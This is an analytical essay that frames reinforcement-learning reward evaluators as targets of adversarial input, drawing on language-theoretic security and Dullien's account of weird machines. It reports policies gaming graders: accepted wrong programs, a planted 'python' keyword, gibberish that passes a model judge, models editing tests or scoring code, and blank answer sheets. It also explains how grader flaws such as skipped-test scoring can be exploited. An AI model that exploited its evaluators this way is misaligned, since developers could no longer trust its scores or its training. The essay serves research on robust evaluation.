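# Reward evaluators as handlers of adversarial input

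## What a reward evaluator is and who chooses its inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more common. The model being trained is called the policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the answers or actions the model could produce for a given task, and each attempt is a sample from it. The evaluator is whatever turns an attempt into a score. Some evaluators are reward programs, which are ordinary code, such as a script that runs tests or compares an answer with a key. Others are model judges, which are trained models that read an attempt and grade it. Developers of large language models use this kind of training for mathematics, programming and tasks in which a model operates a computer over many steps.

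An evaluator is also software that takes input from outside, and its scores shape the input it will get next. Security engineers face a similar situation when a program has to process files or messages from someone who benefits from its mistakes. How close the analogy is depends on the details of training, so it helps to follow a single training step.

### One training step

In an invented programming task, the policy must write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer supplies ten tests, each pairing a list with its correct median, and all ten lists happen to have an odd number of entries. The policy produces eight programs. The evaluator runs each program on the ten tests and returns 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise.

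The training algorithm then compares the eight scores with each other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of evaluator errors, give the usual formula for this comparison. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

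Updating the policy's parameters makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

Now suppose only one of the two passing programs is correct. The other sorts the list and returns the middle entry, which is the median of an odd-length list but usually not of an even-length one. Both programs get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, so the update pushes the policy towards both. The incorrect program is an accepted error, which is an output that the evaluator rewards although it fails the intended task.

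This happens with test suites that people use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on a public set of Python exercises with about three tests each, and checked the rewarded programs against a second suite of about 105 tests per exercise. For one model, in 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the short suite, every program that passed it failed the long one, so those updates reinforced only programs that the longer suite rejects. The longer suite also has faults, and some of its rejections were mistakes, but an audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs of this kind confirmed that 47.57% were wrong.

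### What the policy gets to choose

In the median example, the developer chose the task and the test lists, and the policy chose the program. Who controls what varies with the kind of input the evaluator receives.

The developer has the most control over a reward evaluator's input when the task has a fixed answer, as in most mathematics training. The evaluator extracts a number or formula from the policy's text, normalises it and compares it with a reference. The developer controls everything except that short string. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers of this type and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The most common mistake was rejecting a right answer in an unexpected format, which happened to about 14% of correct responses. But these checkers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi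 describe an audit that found one accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

A program differs from other inputs because the evaluator has to run it. The policy controls a computation on the evaluator's machine, and the evaluator checks that computation only on the test inputs somebody thought to include. A function on lists has infinitely many possible inputs, so ten tests leave almost all of them unchecked. Evaluators therefore tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top thirty agents.

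The policy has the most control over what the evaluator reads when it acts in an environment for many steps and the evaluator inspects the final state. A coding agent can open files, run commands and install packages before the evaluator looks at anything. By the end of a trajectory (the sequence of its actions and the states they lead to), the agent may have affected nearly everything the evaluator reads, including the evaluator's own files if nobody has blocked access to them. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in November 2025 that code execution opens many new routes to unintended solutions, citing the evaluation group METR's observations of models changing the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score.

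*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 evaluators for robot policies, discusses the true-or-false check that many robot benchmarks apply to the last simulated state. Even without tampering, a run can satisfy such a check exactly and still fail the task, because the check covers nothing that happened earlier.

### When a proxy is hackable

The evaluator's score is a proxy for what the developer wants. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of how the two can come apart. A reward function gives each trajectory a return, the (discounted) sum of its rewards, and gives each policy π a value *J*(π), the average return over the trajectories that π produces. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and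 π′ such that

*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because no set of rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than another set.

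The median task fails the test. Let π write a correct program 60% of the time and a rejected one otherwise, so that its proxy and true returns are both 0.6. Let π′ always write the middle-entry program, so that its proxy return is 1 and its true return is 0. One accepted error on one task is enough to build a pair of policies like this.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, no proxy reward is unhackable except in trivial cases. The argument is short for policies that may flip a coin at the start of an attempt. If neither reward is constant and no hackable pair exists, then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its return rises from worst to best under either reward. Any other policy has the same return as the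 mixture at some λ = α under the proxy and at some λ = β under the true reward. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them beats that policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption that no hackable pair exists. So α always equals β, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. An unhackable proxy is therefore either constant or as good as the true reward.

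This standard is strict because it depends on whether a bad change of policy exists anywhere, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes. In the practical sense, reward hacking is an event in a training run in which the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or fails to rise with it. Neither sense requires the policy to understand what it is doing. NIST likewise holds that, when a model cheats in an evaluation, the validity of the measurement depends on the evaluator's intent and not the model's.

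### Why training selects errors

The central argument for treating evaluators as software under attack is that if a bad change exists, training will tend to make it.

1. On some outputs the evaluator's verdict differs from the intended one, and some of these differences are accepted errors.
2. Each update makes outputs more or less likely according to their scores. The intended verdict does not enter the calculation.
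3. An accepted error therefore gets the same push as a real solution with the same score, and a larger one than a near miss that the evaluator correctly rejects.
4. Over many updates, accepted errors that the policy can produce reliably come to fill more of the evaluator's input, unless real solutions crowd them out.

The first three steps are close to bookkeeping. The fourth is an empirical claim, and it holds in some experiments and not in others.

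*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. The policy had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. The proxy reward checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, the proxy score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical explanation late in training cited eight features of the request when only three determined the decision.

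In Zhang's coding models, by contrast, the share of rewarded programs that failed the longer suite did not grow over 400 steps. On new exercises, the main model finished only 0.20 percentage points behind a copy that had trained on the longer suite. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and training rewarded these without making them more common, probably because right and wrong programs that pass in the same group have equal advantages, so training doesn't push the policy from one toward the other. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale. Still, the result limits the argument, since training won't make an error in the policy's favour much more common unless the error is easier to reach than the real solution, or more reliable.

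### Accuracy on a sample and accuracy under search

Developers normally check an evaluator by collecting some outputs, having people or a stronger model label them, and counting how often the evaluator agrees with the labels. A result of 99%, for example, is an average over the outputs in that sample, and training replaces those outputs with others.

Such a sample can miss rare errors that training would reward. Suppose the evaluator always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, which the untrained policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 outputs has about a one in ten chance of containing it, and one appearance would lower the measured accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used 256 attempts per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. In a run of that size, the wrong answer would appear about thirteen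 times even if the policy never changed, and it would earn the full reward each time. If the policy moved entirely to that answer, the evaluator's accuracy on its actual input would be zero, although the 99% would still be correct for the old sample.

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise exact arithmetic checker to see which kinds matter. One of their models reached 85.6% accuracy with the error-free checker and 82.2% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, even though a checker with this kind of error can start training with a very low false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). A policy can learn to exploit this error by writing the word, whereas random errors have no pattern for it to learn.

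Wan and colleagues generalise this by distinguishing where the candidates come from. If someone uses scores to pick demonstrations from a fixed collection or to rank finished policies, whatever produced the candidates had no access to the score. Errors then average out, so good average accuracy is enough. When the score is a training reward, the candidates come from a search for high scores. Wan and colleagues require an evaluator used this way to have "no exploitable region", since one rare region with wrong scores can make the whole score unusable. They add that every agreement rate in their survey was measured on candidates produced without access to the score. Robotics researchers have barely begun to measure how far they can optimise a robot policy against a learned evaluator before the score stops tracking the task.

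Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge mathematics. On a fixed set of hard cases, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it did worse as a training reward than the original model. After about 450 iterations, the reward diverged sharply from the verdicts of a stronger reference model, and the policy was earning it with single symbols and gibberish. A different judge, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, was even more accurate on the fixed set and stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training. The judge that the policy exploited was therefore more accurate on the fixed set than the original model and less accurate than the verdict-only judge, neither of which the policy exploited.

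An evaluator's result on a sample still gives some information. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on a judge that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts peaked at step 200 on an outside medical benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained on a judge with 92% agreement kept improving to the end. A poor result on a sample is a good reason to reject an evaluator, but a good result doesn't establish what a search would find, which depends partly on who is searching. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write patches that pass the tests of 49 bug-fixing tasks without solving them. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a stronger one succeeded on 57.8% with the same tests.

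Security engineers would find that last result familiar, since they rate a defence against a stated attacker and expect the rating to drop when the attacker improves. But the selection argument has not needed security theory so far, and neither does its obvious advice to write better tests. The word "attacker" also needs care, because a gradient update has no intentions. Security research does explain how crafted input can turn a program into an unintended computer, called a weird machine, and which input formats a program can check completely before acting on them. Does any of that help predict which errors training will find, or help build an evaluator that has fewer of them?

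## Weird machines and language-theoretic security

In 2009 the security researchers Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began working on language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a theory of why some software stays insecure however often its developers repair it. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all correctly written dates or all valid image files. The LangSec home page, *The View from the Tower of Babel*, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. The code that handles input is then a recognizer, which decides whether a string belongs to that language.

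### Recognizers that nobody designed

A program that takes input has a recognizer even if its programmers never thought of one, because some inputs pass its checks and others don't. Programmers usually scatter those checks through the code. One function tests the length of a field, another tests much later whether a number is negative, and a third skips its test because its programmer assumed an earlier function had done it. The language the program actually accepts is the set of inputs that pass all these checks, and nobody has written it down. By the time the last check runs, the program may already have acted on part of the input.

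The classic result is a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory for an input such as a user's name, then copies incoming text into it until the text ends. A return address, stored just beyond that stretch, records where in the program the computer should continue once the copying function finishes. If the text is too long, the copying loop overwrites the return address with characters the sender chose, and the computer continues from whatever location those characters encode. Checking the text's length before copying it would have prevented this.

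In early attacks of this kind, the sender's text also carried new machine code for the computer to run. But the program's own code did the copying and the jump, and *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers came to rely more and more on code that was already there. When defenders made the overflowed memory non-executable, an attacker in 1997 redirected the jump to an already loaded library function. By 2000 attackers were chaining several library functions together, and soon they could chain code fragments of any size. Bratus and colleagues call the borrowed operations "weird instructions". One comes from the code that manages free memory, which in a common design stores its list of free blocks in between the blocks. The memory manager relies on the links in this list being correct because only it is supposed to write them. If an overflow changes a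 link, the manager's routine tidying copies a value chosen by the attacker to a location the attacker also chose.

Bratus and colleagues conclude that an exploit is a constructive proof that a program can perform a computation somebody thought no input could trigger. The exploit is an input that triggers the computation, and anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that no such input exists.

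Such beliefs can also go out of date. When email was plain text, experts rightly laughed at a hoax warning that just reading a certain message would harm the computer. A few years later, mail programs displayed messages with active content, and the security advice was to leave mail from strangers unopened.

### Inputs that no program can check

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. In December 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that designers of file formats and network protocols often unknowingly give programmers an equivalent problem to solve.

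No checker can correctly judge every input to a program if the input format is expressive enough to contain arbitrary programs. Suppose a server must accept only inputs that never send data to an outside address. If you add a final instruction that sends data to such an address to a program that otherwise sends nothing, the result breaks the server's rule exactly when the original program finishes. A checker that gave the right verdict on every input would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

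SQL, the language applications use to query databases, is the main example in the LangSec papers. Many web applications build a query by pasting a user's text into a template. If the text contains pieces of SQL, the database executes them, because it accepts any query the application sends. Developers often try to filter such text with regular expressions, patterns that a finite-state machine can check. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it can't keep track of arbitrarily many open parentheses, which SQL allows because its expressions can nest to any depth. One research group had defended a finite-state approximation by arguing that the kind of nesting it couldn't handle did not occur in practice. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, found four cases of it in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely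 used database.

SQL later gained a clause for recursive queries, which made it Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation. Sassaman and colleagues call validation hopeless from that point on, but this is true only of checking what a query will do when it runs. A parser can still check whether the query is well formed, and their own technical report places PostgreSQL's grammar in one of the easy classes. Undecidability also rules out only a checker that is right about every input, so one that rejects some harmless inputs can still be safe.

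Their remedy for SQL, Patterson's tool Dejector, is a checker of this cautious kind. It starts from a set of queries that the application legitimately makes and deletes every rule in the SQL grammar that those queries don't use. A standard tool then turns the remaining rules into a parser. Any query the parser accepts has the same structure as one in the original set, whatever text the user enters. The drawback is that the parser depends on one version of one database's grammar.

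### Two programs that read one message differently

The halting problem also arises when two programs exchange messages. Sassaman and colleagues describe a sender that encodes a message *M* with a function *E* and a receiver that decodes it with a function *D*. The exchange is sound if *D*(*E*(*M*)) = *M* for every message. When the equation fails for some message, the receiver acts on a different message from the one the sender encoded, even though each program may look correct when tested alone.

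Web certificates failed in this way when authorities and browsers read the same bytes differently. A certificate is a signed file in which an authority vouches that a website belongs to a certain owner. The authority reads the name in an applicant's request, checks that the applicant owns that site, and signs. Some authorities read the whole name, while some browsers stopped at the first zero byte, a character that many programs use to mark the end of a text. An applicant could therefore request a name that the authority read as the applicant's own site and the browser read as a bank's. The signature was valid, so the browser accepted the certificate for the bank's site. Programs also disagreed about certificates with several names in one field. For one such certificate, the OpenSSL library returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted two of the others, and Firefox accepted every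 possible name.

The researchers found these errors by giving the same certificate to several parsers and comparing the structures they produced. This method can reveal differences but can't prove there are none, because there are always more inputs to try. An algorithm can determine whether two recognizers for simple languages accept exactly the same inputs, but no algorithm can do this for every pair of recognizers for more complex languages.

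The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the weakest kind of machine that can recognize them. The two questions become undecidable at different levels of the hierarchy.

| Class of language | Weakest machine that recognizes it | Can a program always decide whether a string is valid? | Can a program always decide whether two recognizers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | Yes | Yes |
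| Deterministic context-free | The same plus a stack, with one possible move at each step | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free in general | The same, but able to pursue several possible moves | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Machine whose memory grows only with the input's length | Yes | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | No | No |

### Why LangSec recommends simple languages

Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to use regular or deterministic context-free languages wherever they can. Regular languages cover fixed-length formats and simple patterns. Context-free languages also cover nested structures, such as lists within lists, and are enough for most data. In both classes, a program can always decide whether an input is valid, and two teams that write separate parsers can in principle check that the parsers agree. Since the 1960s, developers have also had tools that generate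 a parser directly from a grammar, so they can keep the parser consistent with the written definition.

For security reasons, they also want the parser itself to be weak. An attacker who takes control of a parser that can do arbitrary computation can then do arbitrary computation too. They therefore treat computational power as a privilege and would give each component only as much as its task requires.

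The advice works well on format strings. C's printing function takes a template of ordinary text mixed with placeholders, and one obscure placeholder makes the function write a number into memory. Some programs passed a user's text to this function as the template, which let any user write to memory. The placeholder syntax and the set of texts without placeholders are both regular, so a small, exact filter solves the problem.

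Existing formats often don't fit the advice. According to the technical report, a format is at least context-sensitive if the value of one field determines the structure of another part, as length fields do in most network protocols. LangSec also conflicts with Postel's law, a founding rule of the internet that tells programmers to be liberal in what they accept from others. Two programs that follow this rule may repair the same malformed message differently.

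A correct recognizer doesn't make the rest of a program correct. Sassaman and colleagues expect it to greatly reduce what an attacker can reach, but they deny that it has any "magical power" to make a system unexploitable. They argue from cases such as SQL and certificates and don't estimate what share of known vulnerabilities a strict recognizer would have stopped.

### A slogan and a definition

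Sergey Bratus, a co-author of the LangSec papers, writes in *What are Weird Machines?* that the phrase "weird machine" dates from his invited talk at a 2009 conference. The phrase referred to an execution model that an attacker finds inside a target and programs with crafted input. Dullien (2011) credited Bratus with the term in a talk to exploit developers and described the ideas behind it as folklore among them.

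LangSec researchers soon used the phrase for almost any result of bad input handling. In slides from that year, Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) say that a weird machine "is born" when input recognition fails. Bratus and Bangert (2013) used the slogan "Any input is a program" in *Page Fault Liberation Army*. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a later commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, ties the phrase to a change in how researchers explain exploits. Researchers used to attribute an exploit to a programmer's mistake, but the commentary attributes it to the target's own working mechanisms. An attacker can reach these mechanisms through many different mistakes, so fixing one mistake leaves them in place.

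Thomas Dullien, who also publishes as Halvar Flake, objected in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) that LangSec writers often define "weird machine" informally and vaguely, and in slightly varying ways. The vagueness matters in practice because a program can mishandle an input without helping an attacker. Dullien wanted definitions precise enough to prove that one program is exploitable and another is not.

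### The intended machine and its emulator

Dullien observes that nobody can define a bug without saying what the program should have been. He calls the ideal version of the program the intended finite-state machine. It has a set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another and may produce an output. A finite-state machine is general enough to describe any program on a real computer because real computers have finite memory, although the number of states can be enormous.

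His example is a small server that keeps secrets. It accepts a pair of numbers, a password *p* and a secret *s*, each 32 bits long. If *p* is new, it stores the pair. If *p* is already stored, it prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. It prints 0 as an error message if either number is zero, or if a new pair arrives when it already holds its maximum of 5,000. Each possible set of stored pairs is one state of the intended machine. Formally the machine is a tuple

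θ = (*Q*, *i*, *F*, Σ, Δ, δ, σ)

where *Q* is the set of states, *i* is the initial state (here, nothing stored), *F* is the set of final states (here empty), Σ and Δ are the possible inputs and outputs, δ gives the next state for each state and input, and σ gives the output.

Nobody can buy this machine. The programmer has a general-purpose computer, whose memory consists of numbered cells, and has to write a program that makes the computer imitate the intended machine. Dullien therefore regards all software as an emulator. Two maps connect the levels:

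- The instantiation map γ takes an intended state to the set of all computer states that can represent it. If the program keeps its pairs in 5,000 numbered slots and two pairs are stored, they can occupy the slots in 5,000 × 4,999 = 24,995,000 ways, and all of those arrangements represent the same intended state.
- The abstraction map α goes back from a computer state to the intended state that it represents. It is a partial map, because many computer states represent nothing.

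The computer states on which α is defined are *sane*. While the program carries out an intended step, for instance after writing the password but before writing the secret, the computer passes through states that α doesn't cover. Dullien calls such a state *transitory* if it inevitably leads to the intended next state before the program prints anything, whatever further input arrives. All remaining states are *weird*. For example, a state with the same password in two slots is weird because the intended machine never stores a password twice.

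A computer usually reaches a weird state through a programming mistake, but a hardware fault or damage to the stored program can also cause one. The program generally can't detect the weird state, so it keeps applying the steps that the programmer wrote for sane states. Each step turns the weird state into another state, which is usually weird too.

### Input as a program

Dullien points out that code and input are mathematically symmetrical, although people usually think of the code as the program and the input as data. Each input makes the machine do something definite, as an instruction would, so a sequence of inputs is a program whose instruction set is the machine's list of possible reactions. An attacker, who controls the input, can therefore see it as a program operating on the contents of memory, just as the programmer sees the code they control as a program operating on input.

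This is harmless as long as the computer stays in sane states, because no sequence of inputs can then do more than the intended machine allows. From a weird state, the same inputs can lead to states that don't exist in the intended machine. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the program's emulated steps operate on weird states. It starts in the weird state that the attacker entered, takes further input as its instructions, and stops when the computer returns to a sane or transitory state.

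Nobody designed the weird machine to be programmed, and programming it is usually awkward. The attacker chooses the order of the instructions but can use only those the program happens to supply, and has to study the program to learn what they do. No one knows in advance how many states the machine can reach or how much it can compute. Dullien suspects that more complex programs generally produce more powerful weird machines, though how a programmer implements each step also matters.

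Exploitation has three steps. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state (setup), moves it into a weird state (entry, which Dullien calls instantiation), and then sends inputs that drive the weird machine (programming) until the program violates a security property. A security property is a statement about the intended machine's inputs and outputs that its designers rely on. An attack that makes the program behave strangely but violates no such property is not an exploit.

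### What the server promises

The secret-keeping server should reveal a secret only to someone who knows or guesses the password. Dullien turns this requirement into a game between two machines, as cryptographers do, and adapts the idea of duelling machines from Vanegue's *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (2014).

1. The attacker commits to an attacking machine, or to a probability distribution over such machines. An attacking machine reads the server's outputs and produces its next inputs.
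2. The defender draws a password and a secret at random.
3. The attacking machine interacts with the server *n*setup times.
4. The defender stores the password and the secret.
5. The attacking machine interacts with the server another *n*exploit times, and wins if the server prints the defender's secret.

The server is secure if every attacker's chance of winning obeys

*P*(win) ≤ (*n*setup + *n*exploit) / 2³²

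The right-hand side is the chance of finding the password by blind guessing, since there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible passwords and each interaction tests one. With ten thousand interactions, that chance is about 2.3 in a million.

Dullien then makes the attacker much stronger by letting them pause the server once, at any moment during step 5, and flip one bit of memory anywhere except in the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers. Real hardware faults have given attackers something close to this ability. He compares two programs that emulate the same intended machine. One stores its pairs in a linked list, which is quick to manage, and the other stores them in a plain array, which it has to search from the beginning every time.

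### One flipped bit in a linked list

In the linked-list version, each entry takes up three cells, which hold a password, a secret, and a link (the number of the cell where the next entry begins). The program keeps a second list for free entries.

The attacker first stores a few pairs, waits for the defender to store theirs, and then retrieves and replaces some of the attacker's own pairs. All of this is ordinary use, and the server is still in a sane state. One of the attacker's entries now links to another that begins at cell 6, and the defender's entry begins right after that one, at cell 9. The attacker then flips the last bit of the link, which changes it from 6 to 7. When the program follows the link, it reads an entry that begins one cell too late.

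| Cell | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the program wrote there | Attacker's password | Attacker's secret | Link | Defender's password | Defender's secret |
| How it reads the cell after the flip | Skipped | Password | Secret | Link | Not part of this entry |

The attacker submits the number in cell 7, which they chose, as a password. The program finds a match, prints cell 8 as if it were the secret, and returns the entry to the list of free entries. To do that, it writes 12, the position of the first free entry, into cell 9, which it treats as the entry's link. Cell 9 holds the defender's password, so that password is now 12. The attacker submits 12 and receives the defender's secret.

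The attack takes nine inputs and succeeds every time, although the security property allows nine inputs only about a two-in-a-billion chance of success. The two inputs after the flip are a short program for the weird machine, and its instruction is the server's ordinary routine for handing out a secret. The computer never executes a foreign instruction or jumps anywhere the programmer did not provide for. Control-flow integrity, a well-known family of defences, checks for such jumps, so it would not detect the attack.

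### Why the row of slots is safe

In the other version each pair sits in one of 5,000 numbered slots, and no cell contains the position of any other cell. Dullien argues that an attacker who can flip a bit here gains almost nothing over one who can't, because the weaker attacker can imitate everything the flip achieves. He goes through what a flip can do to a stored pair:

- It can change a bit of a password or of a secret. The result is a sane state. If the attacker knew the password, the same change is possible without a flip, by retrieving the pair and storing an altered one. If the attacker didn't know it, the altered password is just as unknown as the original.
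- It can turn a password into 0, which makes the entry disappear. This only works on a password whose single 1 bit is the flipped one, so the attacker knows the password and could have removed the entry by asking for it.
- It can turn a secret into 0. This state is weird, but all it yields is a password for which the server prints 0, and anyone can make the server print 0 by sending an invalid request.
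- It can make two stored passwords equal, if they differed only in that bit. This state is weird too. An attacker who knows one of the two passwords and the position of the bit also knows the other, and can ask for both secrets separately.

The imitation sometimes has to put a pair into one particular slot, and the program always uses the first empty one. The weaker attacker must therefore fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and empty them again afterwards, which takes 9,998 extra interactions. Dullien rounds this up to 10,000. So if an attacker with a bit flip wins with some probability in *n* interactions, an attacker without one wins at least as often in *n* + 10,000, and the original security property limits both:

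*P*(win with one flip) ≤ (*n* + 10,000) / 2³²

Dullien concludes more strongly that the flip doesn't give the attacker an advantage of "even a single bit", which means that it can't double the attacker's chances. Strictly, this follows only for attacks of at least 10,000 interactions. In a shorter attack, the flip might more than double the chance of success, but that chance stays below five in a million.

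He lists the possible changes without proof, as something a reader can verify from the code, and omits flips in empty slots. An earlier set of slides, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), covers those. A flip in an empty slot creates either a password whose secret is 0 or a stray secret without a password, and the program overwrites the stray secret the next time it uses the slot.

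The row of slots is therefore safe, because every weird state an attacker can reach leads back to a sane one without revealing anything. The attack on the linked-list program succeeded without any mistake in the code, because the flipped bit came from outside. Dullien therefore separates "provably correct", meaning that no sequence of inputs leads into a weird state, from "non-exploitable", meaning that a given attacker can't benefit from the weird states within reach. A program can have either property without the other. He suspects that the difference between his two programs comes from indirection, where one cell's content determines which other cell the program will use, but he leaves this as a question for further research.

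### Why computing power is the wrong measure

Dullien argues that some academic papers misuse the term "Turing-complete" when they use it to demonstrate the strength of an attack technique. A designer can easily write an intended machine that simulates two counters with operations to raise, lower and test them, which is enough in theory to carry out any computation. Users of that machine can compute whatever they like without violating any security property, because the machine was designed for that. The attack on the linked list, by contrast, computed almost nothing but violated the server's only security property. Dullien therefore argues that an attack paper should show which security property the attack violates, and that a stronger paper would show that the attack can violate all of them.

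Bratus and Bangert, who showed that unexpected parts of a computer are Turing-complete, had already said they would like a finer scale, better suited to measuring the power of exploits.

No such scale exists, and experts have often misjudged what attackers can do with a given fault. Dullien lists faults that much of the field considered useless to attackers until somebody exploited them: memory errors in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips in hardware. Calling a fault harmless means claiming that no harmful program exists for a computer that nobody has programmed. The proof for the row of slots was manageable because the weird states were few and similar.

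### Blocking states instead of techniques

Defenders often respond to a published exploit by blocking the technique it used. Dullien compares this to forbidding one idiom in a programming language. Unless the idiom is indispensable, programmers will find another way to write the same thing. Working around such a defence takes an attacker some effort the first time, but the attacker can usually reuse the workaround, because the next vulnerability in the same target gives rise to a similar weird machine. Attackers even build libraries of these workarounds for the programs they attack regularly.

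He has similar doubts about defences that randomise memory layout. These defences make the weird machine less predictable and so less convenient to program, but an attacker who keeps attacking the same program may find input sequences that work under any layout, or a way to read the layout first.

In the preprint of the 2017 paper, he recommends defences that detect corrupted memory and large classes of weird states, then quickly stop the program. These should work regardless of how the attacker programs the weird machine. His example is the stack cookie, a secret value that the program places next to a return address and checks before using the address. An overflow that runs through the cookie to reach the address changes the value, so the program halts.

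## Reward hacking described as an exploit of the evaluator

Dullien defines an exploit in terms of an intended machine, a program that imitates it, someone who supplies the input, and a security property. Reinforcement learning has a plausible counterpart for each, so we can restate reward hacking in his terms and see where the restatement fails.

### Matching the terms

The intended machine is the evaluator that the designer had in mind. For a programming task, it might read a program, determine whether the program does what the task asks, and return 1 or 0. The emulator is the code that actually runs: a grading script, a test framework, a parser that reads the framework's output, and the operating system they run on.

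The evaluator's input is the policy's output, which can be a few letters, a patch, or everything an agent leaves on disk after hours of work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the same framing to test whether tool-using agents exploit their graders. Its agents write files that a harness (the program that runs and grades attempts) parses and scores, and they may target weaknesses in the task setup, the harness or the parsing.

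A policy also fits the attacker's role in Dullien's game. His attacker commits to a probability distribution over attacking machines before the defender draws a secret. A policy is likewise fixed from when the training program draws a task until the evaluator has scored the attempts. But Dullien's attacker commits only once, while training repeats the game with a new distribution that depends on the earlier scores.

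The security property is that full reward is no likelier than chance unless the policy did the task.

| Dullien's term | Reward evaluator | Ten-question example below |
|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | The evaluator the designer had in mind | Reads ten answers and rewards ten right ones |
| Emulator | The code that runs | A script that counts mistakes |
| Input | The policy's output | An answer sheet |
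| Security property | Full reward is no likelier than chance unless the policy did the task | A policy without knowledge passes no more often than a guesser |
| Weird state | A state of the running evaluator that the designer's evaluator is never in, even between steps | "Finished, no mistakes, no answers read" |
| Exploit | An output that earns full reward by way of such a state | A blank sheet |

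### Ten questions with four options

Suppose an evaluator asks ten questions with four options each and gives a reward of 1 only if all ten answers are right. The designer puts the right options in random positions. A policy that knows nothing about the subject passes an attempt with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. In *N* independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once obeys

*P*(pass without knowledge) ≤ *N* × 4⁻¹⁰

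This is the same kind of bound as the one on Dullien's server, with about a million possible answer sheets instead of 4.3 billion possible passwords. An exploit beats the bound without requiring knowledge of the answers.

For example, the script might count the answers on the submitted sheet that differ from the key and give the reward if the count is zero. The designer assumed that every sheet has ten answers. A blank sheet contains no mistakes, so it passes. The script is then in the state "finished, no mistakes, no answers read". The evaluator the designer intended has no such state, because it finishes only after reading ten answers.

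SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which documents the program that grades SWE-bench, describes a guard against a very similar error. The program computes the share of target tests that passed, and it returns 1 if its lists of passes and failures are both empty. A comment in the code explains that a skipped target test has to count as a failure because otherwise a patch that makes every target test skip would leave both lists empty, and the program would score the bug as fully fixed.

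Even without an exploit, the bound weakens at the scale of training. In a run of 128,000 attempts, the size Egashira and colleagues used, a guessing policy would have about an 11% chance of at least one lucky pass. Ten million attempts would yield about ten lucky passes. Once *N* exceeds 4¹⁰, the right-hand side is larger than 1 and the inequality no longer rules anything out. A designer can instead limit the rate of lucky passes, which stays at one in a million however long the run is. Another option is to double the number of questions to twenty, so that ten million attempts would yield only about 0.00001 lucky passes on average.

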